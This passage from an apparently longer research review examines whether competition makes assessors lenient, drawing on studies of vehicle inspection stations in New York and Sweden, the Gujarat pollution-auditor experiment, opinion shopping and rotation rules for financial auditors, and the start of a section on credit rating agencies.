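Stations earn little from the test itself, because the state fixes its price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. They have more to gain from future repairs. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and a typical gross margin of 50%. If returning drivers brought all that work to the station, a failure would cost it roughly $50 a year in lost profit. Few drivers are that loyal, so this is an upper limit for such a car. A failure can also bring immediate repair work, but the driver can have the car repaired and retested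 elsewhere.

Stations that gained from leniency also risked detection. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and covert checks, at least one per station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year, together affecting fewer than 2% of stations.

Losing business threatens new stations most. About 40% closed within a year, and another 34% in their second year. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers use leniency to break into the market. Consistent with this, their table shows new stations' pass rates rising about four times as steeply with each additional rival as those of established stations.

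By their estimates, new stations with no rivals had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points lower than established stations with no rivals. A new station would need more than four rivals within two blocks to become more lenient than an established one. Only about 6% of stations had that many, so new stations were probably stricter in most of the state. This supports the idea that newcomers respond strongly to competition, but it does not show that they generally start a race to the bottom.

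Bennett and colleagues also argue that fixed prices make leniency worse, because a station that cannot offer a cheaper test has to compete on other things, and drivers care most about whether they pass. This is plausible, but they could test it only by comparing stations on either side of the boundary between the $27 and $11 zones. The effect of competition did not clearly differ between the two zones, which suggests that the level of the fixed price doesn't matter much. The comparison cannot show what would happen if stations set their own prices. Stations in Fresno did, charging from about $20 to $65, and drivers there still rewarded leniency.

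### Sweden opens its inspections to competition

Sweden set up its market with these problems in mind. A state-controlled company had a monopoly on inspections until July 2010, when the government let in private firms. The number of stations for light vehicles rose from 190 to 422 by August 2015. Each firm needs accreditation, and the Swedish Transport Agency visits stations and analyses their results. Firms may set their own prices but may not sell repairs or anything else, so a station gains nothing from a driver's future repair work. It also loses a re-inspection fee if it passes a car that should fail.

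*Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte, 2018), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, suggests that competition made vehicle inspectors more lenient. The later published version of the essay on leniency covers 22.5 million tests and follows each station over time as rivals opened within 28 kilometres. A fourth rival raised a station's pass rate by about 0.8%.

A simple comparison between stations gave an effect only half as large, probably because stations prefer to open where cars are in poor condition and re-inspections are common. To correct for this, the researchers used each municipality's population to predict how many rivals a station would have, then estimated the effect of competition from the predicted number, which raised the estimate to 1.9%. This estimate is valid only if population affects pass rates solely through the number of rivals. But growing towns may also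 attract people with better cars, and the study could adjust for this only with local figures on income, owners' ages and the age of cars. The Swedish researchers knew each station's monthly pass rate but not the details of each car, so their adjustment is cruder than the one in New York.

For that reason the lower figure is safer. It is not directly comparable with the New York estimate, because the Swedish measure includes rivals 20 kilometres away while the New York measure excludes those three blocks away. But the effect has the same direction in Sweden, even without repair income or fixed prices. Inspectors who don't do repairs may have less incentive to be lenient, but they still have some.

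The results for new stations are also similar in the two countries. Established Swedish stations had an average pass rate 0.84 percentage points higher than new ones, without adjusting for differences in the cars. New stations may be stricter, or they may attract drivers whose cars have already failed elsewhere.

Competition also had legitimate benefits for Swedish drivers. Habte found that stations with more rivals stayed open longer, and that shorter journeys to a station were worth around 100 kronor to the average driver. Returning to a monopoly would prevent a fairly small rise in undeserved passes, but drivers would lose these benefits.

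### How far the results apply to certifiers

Competition on leniency should be unusually strong in car inspection, for two reasons. First, the driver wants only a pass, and nobody who matters to him asks which station gave it. The workshop that makes pump fittings has a customer who could insist on a certifier known for strictness, although that customer may not bother. Second, a driver can change stations more easily than a workshop can change certifiers. If he fails, he can try another garage the same afternoon, for $11 in much of New York, and he needs another test within a year or two anyway.

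The Swedish results slightly weaken the first of these points. Swedish inspectors check brakes and steering as well as emissions, so owners have some reason to want an honest inspection, but pass rates still rose with competition.

Other differences suggest that certifiers could be more lenient than garages. An ISO auditor has much more discretion than a New York vehicle inspector, whose test leaves almost nothing to judgement. The inspector can only be lenient by committing fraud, and the state checks every station at least once a year.

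In New York, drivers of older and newer cars chose and paid for tests at the same stations, but extra competitors raised pass rates only for the group whose test rules made cheating easy. If certifiers respond in the same way, competition should affect findings that depend on an auditor's discretion more than findings the auditor can check against a fixed limit.

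## What changes when the audited plant no longer chooses and pays the auditor?

Drivers in New York and Sweden could take their cars to any inspection station, so those studies cannot show what happens when clients have no choice. In 2009 the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let researchers take the choice of auditor away from some factories, picked by lottery, and leave it with others. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the two-year experiment.

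### An audit system that nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to undergo independent audits in addition to inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funded an evaluation of this audit scheme.) Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and the boiler smoke, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the board.

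The system had strong safeguards on paper. The board recertified each four-person team every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors for false reports, and it could close a plant that failed to file one.

Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Low prices also suggested this. Plants that disclosed a price paid 24,000 rupees (about $500) on average, and interviewees said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add in their report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting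 firms*, that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the board did nothing with the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

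### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private audit firm. (Engineering colleges audited the most polluting class of plants, which the study left out.) The lottery put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
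- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.
- Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these clients, back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

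Each part changes an auditor's incentive to be lenient. An auditor assigned by lottery does not lose the client by being strict. Back-checks make exposure more likely. If an auditor falsifies the results of ten visits, there is only about an 11% chance that the checkers follow up none of them. A fee well above the market price also gives the auditor more to lose if the board strikes it off, although the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year.

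### Readings piled up just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the limit and 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. Back-checks at the same plants put 59% of readings above the limit and only 19% in that range.

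If plants had caused this bunching by aiming to pass by a narrow margin, the back-check readings would also have bunched below the limit, and they did not.

The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Overstating a clean plant's pollution would not help the plant, so some auditors had probably not measured at all. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to sample and document a very low one.

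Across all eight pollutants in the analysis, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but the back-checks found that only 56% were. If auditors never failed a compliant reading, they must have passed about 65% of those that should have failed. Researchers cannot calculate this figure for ISO certifiers because nobody repeats their audits.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, which weakens the comparison. A plant could run its filters for the audit and then switch them off, so an honest auditor would record a lower reading than the back-check. This may explain part of the gap, but it would not explain why nearly three quarters of the particulate readings fell in one narrow band, and the plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates.

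### The effect on the reports

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked plants in both groups. The estimates by Duflo and colleagues imply the following shares of readings, across all pollutants:

| | Auditors | Back-checks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, plant hired its auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| Within the limit, new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 |
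| Just below the limit, plant hired its auditor | 37% | 10% | 27 |
| Just below the limit, new rules | 18% | 9% | 9 |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. They nearly disappeared for air pollutants but fell by only about 60% for water pollutants. Some bunching just below the limit also remained, with auditors reporting 39% of particulate readings there, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

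Individual audit firms reported readings as compliant less often under the new scheme, so better firms joining it does not explain its more accurate reports. Nine firms in 2009 and 15 in 2010 worked for both groups of plants at the same time, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the lottery had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

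This comparison may also be biased, because firms that were good at pleasing clients may have attracted particular kinds of plant. Duflo and colleagues therefore also compared the gap between audit and back-check within each firm. By this measure, the new rules removed about half of the usual underreporting, but the estimate is imprecise, and a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in eight. A firm could also have sent its most careful team to the plants where back-checks were likely. That would still be a response to the rules, but part of the improvement would have come from sending less careful teams to the firm's other clients.

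About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, and assigning auditors does not stop a plant from avoiding the audit altogether. The results on accuracy held up when the researchers gave more weight to filing plants that resembled those that did not file.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had engineers measure emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed a report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.40). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction.

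Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses up in a river, was about 150 milligrams per litre under the new rules and 300 under the old ones. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The overall estimate also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants among those that hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect dropped to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had bad records and their other readings were also high.

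The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the board's penalties probably explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports would matter much less to plants if the regulator never punished them.

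The board also ran a parallel trial that raised the number of government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year at randomly chosen plants. The extra inspections more than doubled the number of citations, but in a preliminary analysis the estimated reduction in pollution was only 0.1 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The estimates for the two trials are too imprecise to establish that better audits reduced pollution more than extra inspections did.

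### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform mattered, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or share it with the plant, and go on inventing readings. Without random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip it.

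The bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for the trend, while reports on the other plants hardly changed. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and showed each one how accurate its first-year readings had been. Reported pollution fell during each year, perhaps because the plants were cleaning up. If it fell partly because auditors were getting used to their plants, as the FDA's investigators seem to have done, assigning new auditors would also have produced a jump.

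The evidence on back-checks is thinner. Auditors hired by the plants themselves had not expected the colleges to back-check their work. When the colleges did, audit firms whose clients had recently received such a visit reported more accurately on plants that had hired them. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors realised they could be caught, but call the evidence tentative.

The Gujarat experiment compared plants that could choose among many auditors with plants that had no choice, so it supports the prediction that leniency shrinks when somebody else assigns the assessor. Because it did not vary the number of competitors, it does not show whether ten rival auditors would be more lenient than three. It also changed choice and payment together, so it cannot separate their effects, as the records of social audits partly could.

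Competition in this market did not always reward leniency. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence, from a companion study of theirs, that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Presumably some plants wanted to know how much they polluted, or feared the board enough to want a credible report.

The report to 3ie estimates that the arrangement costs an extra $400 or so a year per plant for proper audits and $180 for back-checks. It proposes that the board collect this money from the plants, since the principle that polluters pay is well established in Indian law. The researchers estimate that the benefits of cleaner air and water were several times larger than the costs, but this estimate relies on pollution charges from China and Colombia, and they do not treat it as firm. They also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a period longer than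 two years.

### What Gujarat and others adopted

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the new rules did not take effect until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed fee.

The board left out the on-site back-checks. 3ie reports that, as of 2019, board officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and kept the others for later. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The omission is serious if Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts depend on each other. A plant can no longer pick a lenient auditor, but it can still offer a bribe to the one it gets, and a desk review is unlikely to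 catch a plausible invented number. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on how accurate the reports have been since 2015.

The pollution boards of two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. Neither state had a system of independent audits to reform, and national rules only required plants to certify their own compliance once a year.

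On 29 August 2025, India's national government issued the Environment Audit Rules. The rules assign registered auditors at random, according to a summary by TaxTMI, an Indian tax and legal information service. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government-appointed agency certifies and monitors the auditors. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published in Law and Other Things, argues that unclear lines of authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

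## Do companies shop for lenient financial auditors, and does forced rotation stop them?

Gujarat's regulator stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. Few governments have done this for the financial auditors of listed companies, but several have limited how long a company may keep the same auditor, for fear that the two become too close.

Companies rarely change auditors unless they have to. According to Oxera's *Competition and choice in the UK audit market* (2006), about 4% of British listed companies switched auditor in a year, and only 2% of the hundred largest did. At a steady 4%, an auditor could expect to keep a new client for 25 years. This makes each client valuable, and auditors might compete for one by charging less or by being more lenient.

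### Do auditors discount the first audit?

Many researchers have found lower audit fees in the year a company changes auditor, which looks like low-balling. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2020), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, showed that the usual test is biased. Auditors do part of their work before the final accounts are ready, so when a company changes auditor midway through the year, the old and new firms usually share this work, but the company has to disclose only the new firm's fee.

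Suppose a full audit costs €100,000, and the old auditor did €15,000 worth of the work before leaving. The new auditor charges the normal rate for the rest. A researcher who sees only the new auditor's €85,000 fee will wrongly record a 15% discount.

Huang, Huang and Hairston (2026) corrected for the bias in a follow-up on foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States, using 5,568 company-years from 2007 to 2018, and still found discounts. *Audit fees during initial engagement in Malaysia* found price cutting between 1996 and 2006 even though companies there published their audit fees. It predates the correction, so it may overstate the discounts.

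Not every new client gets a discount. In *Pricing of Risky Initial Audit Engagements*, Elliott, Ghosh and Peltier studied American companies that reported trouble when they changed auditor, such as a disagreement with the old one or doubts about management's integrity. These companies paid more than others in the first year, but only if they hired one of the Big Four, the largest audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

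It is clearer that auditors offer discounts than that discounted audits are worse. Huang and colleagues found mixed evidence on quality. Cameran, Francis and others (2015) found that when Italian law forced companies to change auditor, the new auditors charged less than normal in the first year, although they worked more hours, and then charged more in later years. This fits DeAngelo's account of low-balling and gives no sign that auditors recover the discount by skimping on the first audit.

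### Why the obvious test misleads

An audit ends with an opinion, which is usually clean. But the auditor may qualify it or warn that the company might not survive the coming year (a going-concern warning). Unfavourable opinions are associated with falling share prices and can make it harder to raise money, so managers have reason to look for an auditor who will not give one.

The obvious way to test for opinion shopping is to check whether companies get better opinions after they switch auditors. Chow and Rice (1982) found that American companies switched more often after a qualified opinion. But those that switched did not systematically move to auditors who had qualified fewer opinions, and they did not tend to get cleaner opinions afterwards. Later American researchers got similar results, and many concluded that opinion shopping either did not happen or did not work.

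Switching auditors can improve a company's chance of a clean opinion even if companies that switch receive fewer clean opinions than those that stay. Suppose 100 companies received an unfavourable opinion last year. Fifty are recovering, and they stay because their auditors will give 70% of them a clean opinion this year. The other fifty are still in trouble, and they switch because new auditors would give 40% of them a clean opinion, compared with 20% from their present auditors. A researcher will see clean opinions for 70% of the companies that stayed and 40% of those that switched, so switching will look useless or even harmful, although it doubled the switchers' chances.

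The comparison also misses opinion shopping by companies that keep their current auditor because it is already lenient.

### Lennox's method

What matters is the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Nobody can observe that, but Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, found a way to estimate it. He applied the method to British companies and then, in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), to American ones. It has four steps:

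1. Build a model of how likely a company is to receive an unfavourable opinion, given its last opinion, its profits, debts, size and growth, and whether it dismissed its auditor. The model allows new auditors to treat the same facts differently from auditors whom the company has kept.
2. Use the model to calculate two probabilities for every company: *P*₀, its chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor, and *P*₁, its chance if it dismisses the auditor.
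3. Take the difference, *P*₀ − *P*₁. A company with *P*₀ = 80% and *P*₁ = 60% gains 20 percentage points by switching. One with *P*₀ = 2% and *P*₁ = 4% does better to stay.
4. Test whether this difference helps to predict which companies actually dismissed their auditors, after allowing for other reasons to change.

The last step uses the equation

chance of dismissal = *F*(*θ*₀ + *θ*₁(*P*₀ − *P*₁) + *θ*₂*Z*)

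where *Z* stands for the other reasons and *F* turns the total into a probability. If *θ*₁ is positive, companies leave auditors who are likely to be harsh on them and stay with those who are not.

Lennox found that British companies from 1988 to 1994 would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to keep their auditors. The American data covered 18,445 cases from 1996 to 1998 in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. New auditors were harsher than existing ones towards companies with a clean record, but more lenient towards companies whose last opinion had been unfavourable. Companies' decisions to keep or dismiss their auditors followed this pattern, and *θ*₁ was positive and far from zero.

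Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. Changing auditors cut the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in these cases, but raised it by nearly 2 points in the others. Across all 828 dismissals, the average reduction is less than 2 points, which helps explain why earlier researchers, who pooled all dismissals, found no effect.

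The shopping dismissals also came later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 for the others. Waiting gives a company a better idea of what its auditor will write and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

The American result is striking because the United States already had rules meant to expose this behaviour. A listed company that changed auditor had to report the change promptly and disclose any recent disagreement or unfavourable opinion. British companies did not even have to notify the stock exchange. The American rules may have discouraged some shopping, but they did not end it.

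The method's main weakness is that it estimates how new auditors behave from the companies that switched. Suppose a troubled company appoints new managers who replace the auditor and also rescue the business. The company's next audit opinion will be better whoever writes it, but the model will count the improvement as the new auditor's leniency.

The 17% is also rough, because Lennox counted every dismissal that lowered the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion, however slightly and whatever the company's motive. About 7% of the opinions in his sample were unfavourable. If the companies with unfavourable opinions were the ones that stood to gain from changing auditors, about 7% of dismissals made for unrelated reasons would count as shopping by coincidence. The true share could therefore be nearer 10% than 17%.

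Some evidence from inside the companies supports Lennox's reading. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its relations with the auditor, approved 65% of ordinary dismissals but only 38% of those that the model classed as shopping. Independent directors were also more likely to leave the committee after it had disapproved of such a dismissal. Lennox could not tell how many dismissals the committees prevented, because companies disclosed the committee's view only when they changed auditor.

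### A lenient auditor or a different opinion?

A company can gain from switching auditors without finding a lenient one, since honest auditors can disagree and a new one may know less. Lennox (1998), in *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers switched auditors to avoid qualified reports, and that switching made the reports less accurate because the new auditors were less well informed.

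Companies' accounts and audit fees after a switch can help separate these explanations. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, applied Lennox's method to American companies after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which had made independent audit committees responsible for hiring auditors. They still found shopping. In the year after a shopping switch, companies made larger discretionary accruals (adjustments to profit that depend on managers' estimates) and more often had to restate their accounts. These companies also paid higher audit fees than others.

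Choi and colleagues conclude that the new auditors gave up some independence in return for the fees. Higher fees alone would not prove this, since Elliott and colleagues found that the Big Four charge risky new clients more anyway. The restatements are stronger evidence. But companies that shop for auditors are often in difficulty, and their managers may overstate results under any auditor. Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing similar companies, though they could match them only on recorded characteristics.

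According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the later published version of this research covers 11,628 company-years at distressed companies and found that most of these companies engaged in opinion shopping. That figure includes companies that stayed with their auditor when staying offered better odds of a favourable opinion, so a company that chose at random would meet the definition about half the time. The more informative finding, reported in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, is that companies that switched to get a better opinion tended to go to auditors outside the Big Four with weak reputations, whose other clients also got poorer audits.

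Some shopping seems harmless. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017. The moves helped them avoid going-concern warnings. But the companies that avoided a warning this way tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices that seldom gave false alarms. Their later earnings figures were more reliable than those of companies that had failed to avoid a warning. Many of them had probably left an office that was too pessimistic.

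Companies can also look for a more lenient partner, the senior accountant who runs the audit and signs the opinion. Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that companies did this successfully in China, where competition between audit firms is fierce, auditors face little risk of being sued and audit firms do little to keep their partners consistent. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies got more favorable opinions by changing audit firm, but no evidence that changing partner helped. Audit firms can apparently prevent shopping among partners by keeping them consistent.

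### Do more rivals make shopping easier?

*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct test of whether the number of competing auditors affects opinion shopping. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires auditors to judge a company's internal controls, the routines that prevent mistakes and fraud in its accounts. An auditor who finds a "material weakness" must issue an adverse opinion, but one who classes the fault as a "significant deficiency" needs to tell only the company's managers and audit committee.

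The distinction is much like the one between major and minor nonconformities in an ISO audit. It depends on how likely the auditor judges a serious error to be, and honest auditors can disagree about that. A lenient auditor can therefore help a client without writing anything plainly false.

Newton and colleagues used Lennox's method on 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011. All the companies started with a Big Four auditor, and 322 dismissed it. They measured competition within each metropolitan area in three ways. One was an index of how evenly the audit firms shared the market. The other two measured the gap in market share between the company's auditor and its closest rival, across the whole area or within the company's industry. A small gap means the company has a close substitute for its auditor.

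Companies succeeded in shopping for clean control opinions, most strongly in competitive markets. The main version of the test detected shopping only in the more competitive half of markets, under every measure of competition used. An alternative version, which used the model's raw scores instead of probabilities, detected it in both halves. Competition therefore seems to make shopping easier, but shopping may not depend on it.

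The evidence was weaker for companies that would accept only another Big Four firm, which makes sense because they had only three possible replacements. Signs of shopping appeared in every version of the test for the 85 dismissals in the second half of the financial year, but in only some versions for the 237 earlier dismissals.

Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions after 2002, which seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but the difference is probably due to the samples. Fewer than 1% of the companies in Newton and colleagues' sample received a going-concern warning, because clients of the Big Four are mostly large and healthy. The companies most anxious to avoid a warning tend to use smaller auditors.

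Competition could also affect audits in ways other than shopping. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) found that companies restated their accounts more often in areas where auditors competed more. They suggest that auditors there had to compete heavily on fees, which would point to shallower work. By contrast, Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) reported that auditors in concentrated American markets tolerated more manipulation of earnings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found no evidence in 2008 that high concentration made audits worse.

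Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure competition. Most use concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold the market. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* criticises the 2013 and 2016 studies for treating concentration and competition as the same thing. Four firms with equal shares might compete for every client or avoid pursuing one another's clients. In Oxera's British figures, the Big Four earned 99% of the audit fees of the 350 largest companies and tenders were rare, which looks more like the second case.

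Restatements are also an imperfect measure of audit quality, because someone must first find the error. If companies in competitive areas change auditors more often, new auditors there will catch more of their predecessors' mistakes, and some of the extra restatements could be a benefit of competition. The finding on control opinions does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that nearby rivals encourage leniency.

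### What the rotation rules require

Rotation can mean changing the audit partner or the audit firm. A new partner brings a new perspective, but the firm still has its files and junior staff, and still wants to keep the client. When the firm changes, the old firm loses the income from the client, and the new firm starts without the old firm's files or staff.

| | Partner | Audit firm |
|---|---|---|
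| United States | Changes after 5 years | No limit |
| European Union | Changes after 7 years, may return after 3 | Changes after 10 years; up to 20 with a tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Italy | Has rotated since 2006 | Has rotated since 1975 |
| South Korea | Not the main safeguard | After 6 years of free choice, the regulator appoints an auditor for 3 |

The American board that oversees auditors consulted on mandatory firm rotation in 2011 but dropped the idea in 2013 after strong resistance from companies and politicians. The EU adopted mandatory rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers in 2014 (FM magazine, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*, 2014), and the rules took effect in June 2016. The reform also severely limited the other services an audit firm may sell to a company it audits, according to *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* (Basioudis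 and colleagues, 2024).

South Korea's rule, which took effect after a 2018 law, is the only one of the four that does not let the company choose its next auditor. In 2024 the country's financial regulator announced that it would relax the rule for companies with good oversight of their audits.

### A familiar auditor or an ignorant one

Forcing companies to change auditors should reduce the kind of harm from familiarity seen in the FDA's inspection records, but a new auditor has to learn the business. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that American companies' accounts were more often fraudulent in the first three years with an auditor, and found no sign that fraud became more likely after many years. Companies that plan a fraud may change auditor first, so the new auditor's ignorance may not be the only reason. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that long relationships are the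 main danger.

Audits are also weaker at first when the change of auditor is forced. In the Netherlands, errors were more likely in first-year audits under the new rules, and audit firms' discounts to large, prestigious clients may have made this worse. Rotation still gained broad support there, even among auditors. In Italy, Cameran, Francis and others found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a forced change and improved later.

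In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) studied Italian rules under which a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew twice, up to nine years in all. Audit quality was higher in the last term, when the auditor could no longer hope for renewal, than in the first two. Investors also seemed to trust the accounts more in the last term.

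This is fairly good evidence that the wish to keep a client affects an auditor's work. But auditors in their last term also know the company best and may want to leave nothing embarrassing for their successors to find, and either would also improve the final audits.

If 4% of clients leave each year, a ten-year limit on tenure cuts the expected length of a new relationship from 25 years to about eight. In the early years, the gain from leniency and the business at risk shrink together, as they do when margins fall generally. The gain disappears only near the end of the term, when the auditor still has other business to lose, which fits the improvement in Italy.

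The EU's extension weakens even this effect, because an auditor that can bid for another ten years has the most to gain from pleasing the client in its tenth year.

Evidence on the EU rule itself is still mixed. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) examined 6,103 company-years in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022. It compared the "key audit matters" that auditors publish, which are the areas of the accounts they consider most significant. These changed considerably when a company changed audit firm, but little when the audit partner changed. A different list does not prove a better audit, because audit firms may simply differ in what they usually report.

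Italy requires companies to rotate both their audit firm and their audit partner, so the effects of the two can be compared. In *Empirical evidence*, a summary of their research, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio found no gain in audit quality from changing the firm once they had allowed for changes of partner. If this holds elsewhere, changing the partner brings most of the benefit of rotation without the loss of knowledge that comes with a new firm.

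### Could rotation increase shopping?

Rotation ends one kind of opinion shopping, in which a company keeps an auditor indefinitely because it is lenient. Newton and colleagues found signs that some companies did this. But the company still chooses the successor, and it has to choose more often. In Britain before the EU rule, about four in a hundred listed companies picked a new auditor each year. With a ten-year limit, ten in a hundred must at least hold a tender each year. For the hundred largest companies, the increase is fivefold.

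Whenever a company puts its audit out to tender, bidders can hint that they would be lenient about a disputed figure. Some respondents warned of this when the American board consulted on firm rotation. A former chief executive of Deloitte added that a rotation rule would let companies "disguise opinion shopping" by presenting a change they wanted as one the law required. Investors and regulators treat an unexpected change of auditor as a possible warning, especially late in the year, but an expected change gives them no such signal.

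A scheduled change of auditor is also less useful to a company shopping for leniency, because it may not come in the year the company needs a better opinion. A company that gets into trouble before the scheduled change must still dismiss its auditor and explain why if it wants to switch. The risk is greatest when a company nears the limit with a known problem, since it can then look for a lenient successor without attracting attention. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

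Rotation may also change how many audit firms can compete. It could open the market to smaller firms, or favour large ones with the staff to keep writing bids. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (Ennis, 2026) discusses arguments for both effects and uses the EU rule to test them. If small firms gained clients, companies would have more auditors to shop among, and the American evidence suggests that companies that shop for auditors prefer smaller firms.

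South Korea's system avoids this problem for three years in every nine, because the appointed auditor has not competed for the work and the company cannot reject one that seems strict. As in Gujarat, the drawback is that companies cannot pick an auditor for its expertise, and the regulator has to match auditors to companies well. During the six years of free choice, a Korean company can shop for a lenient auditor as it could anywhere else, but it knows that an auditor it did not choose will eventually examine the same accounts.

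## Why did new competitors lower standards in some rating markets and not in others?

Most studies of auditors and garages compare places with more rivals to places with fewer. With rating agencies, researchers can instead study what happened when a newcomer entered a market that one or two agencies had long controlled. In 2002 the head of Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, told the American securities regulator that newcomers tended to win clients by offering higher ratings (recounted in Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012, *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*). He had an interest in keeping newcomers out, and he was wrong about insurance companies, though he may have been right about company bonds.

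### Fitch against Moody's and S&P

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American company bonds until the late 1990s. Fitch, an old but small agency, then grew through mergers. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

It grew unevenly. Its average share went from 8% to 28% in construction between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, but only from 12% to 15% in transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's share of each industry's ratings in each year as their measure of competition. They then asked whether the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave changed more where Fitch grew faster, after allowing for nationwide trends and permanent differences between industries. They looked at three things:

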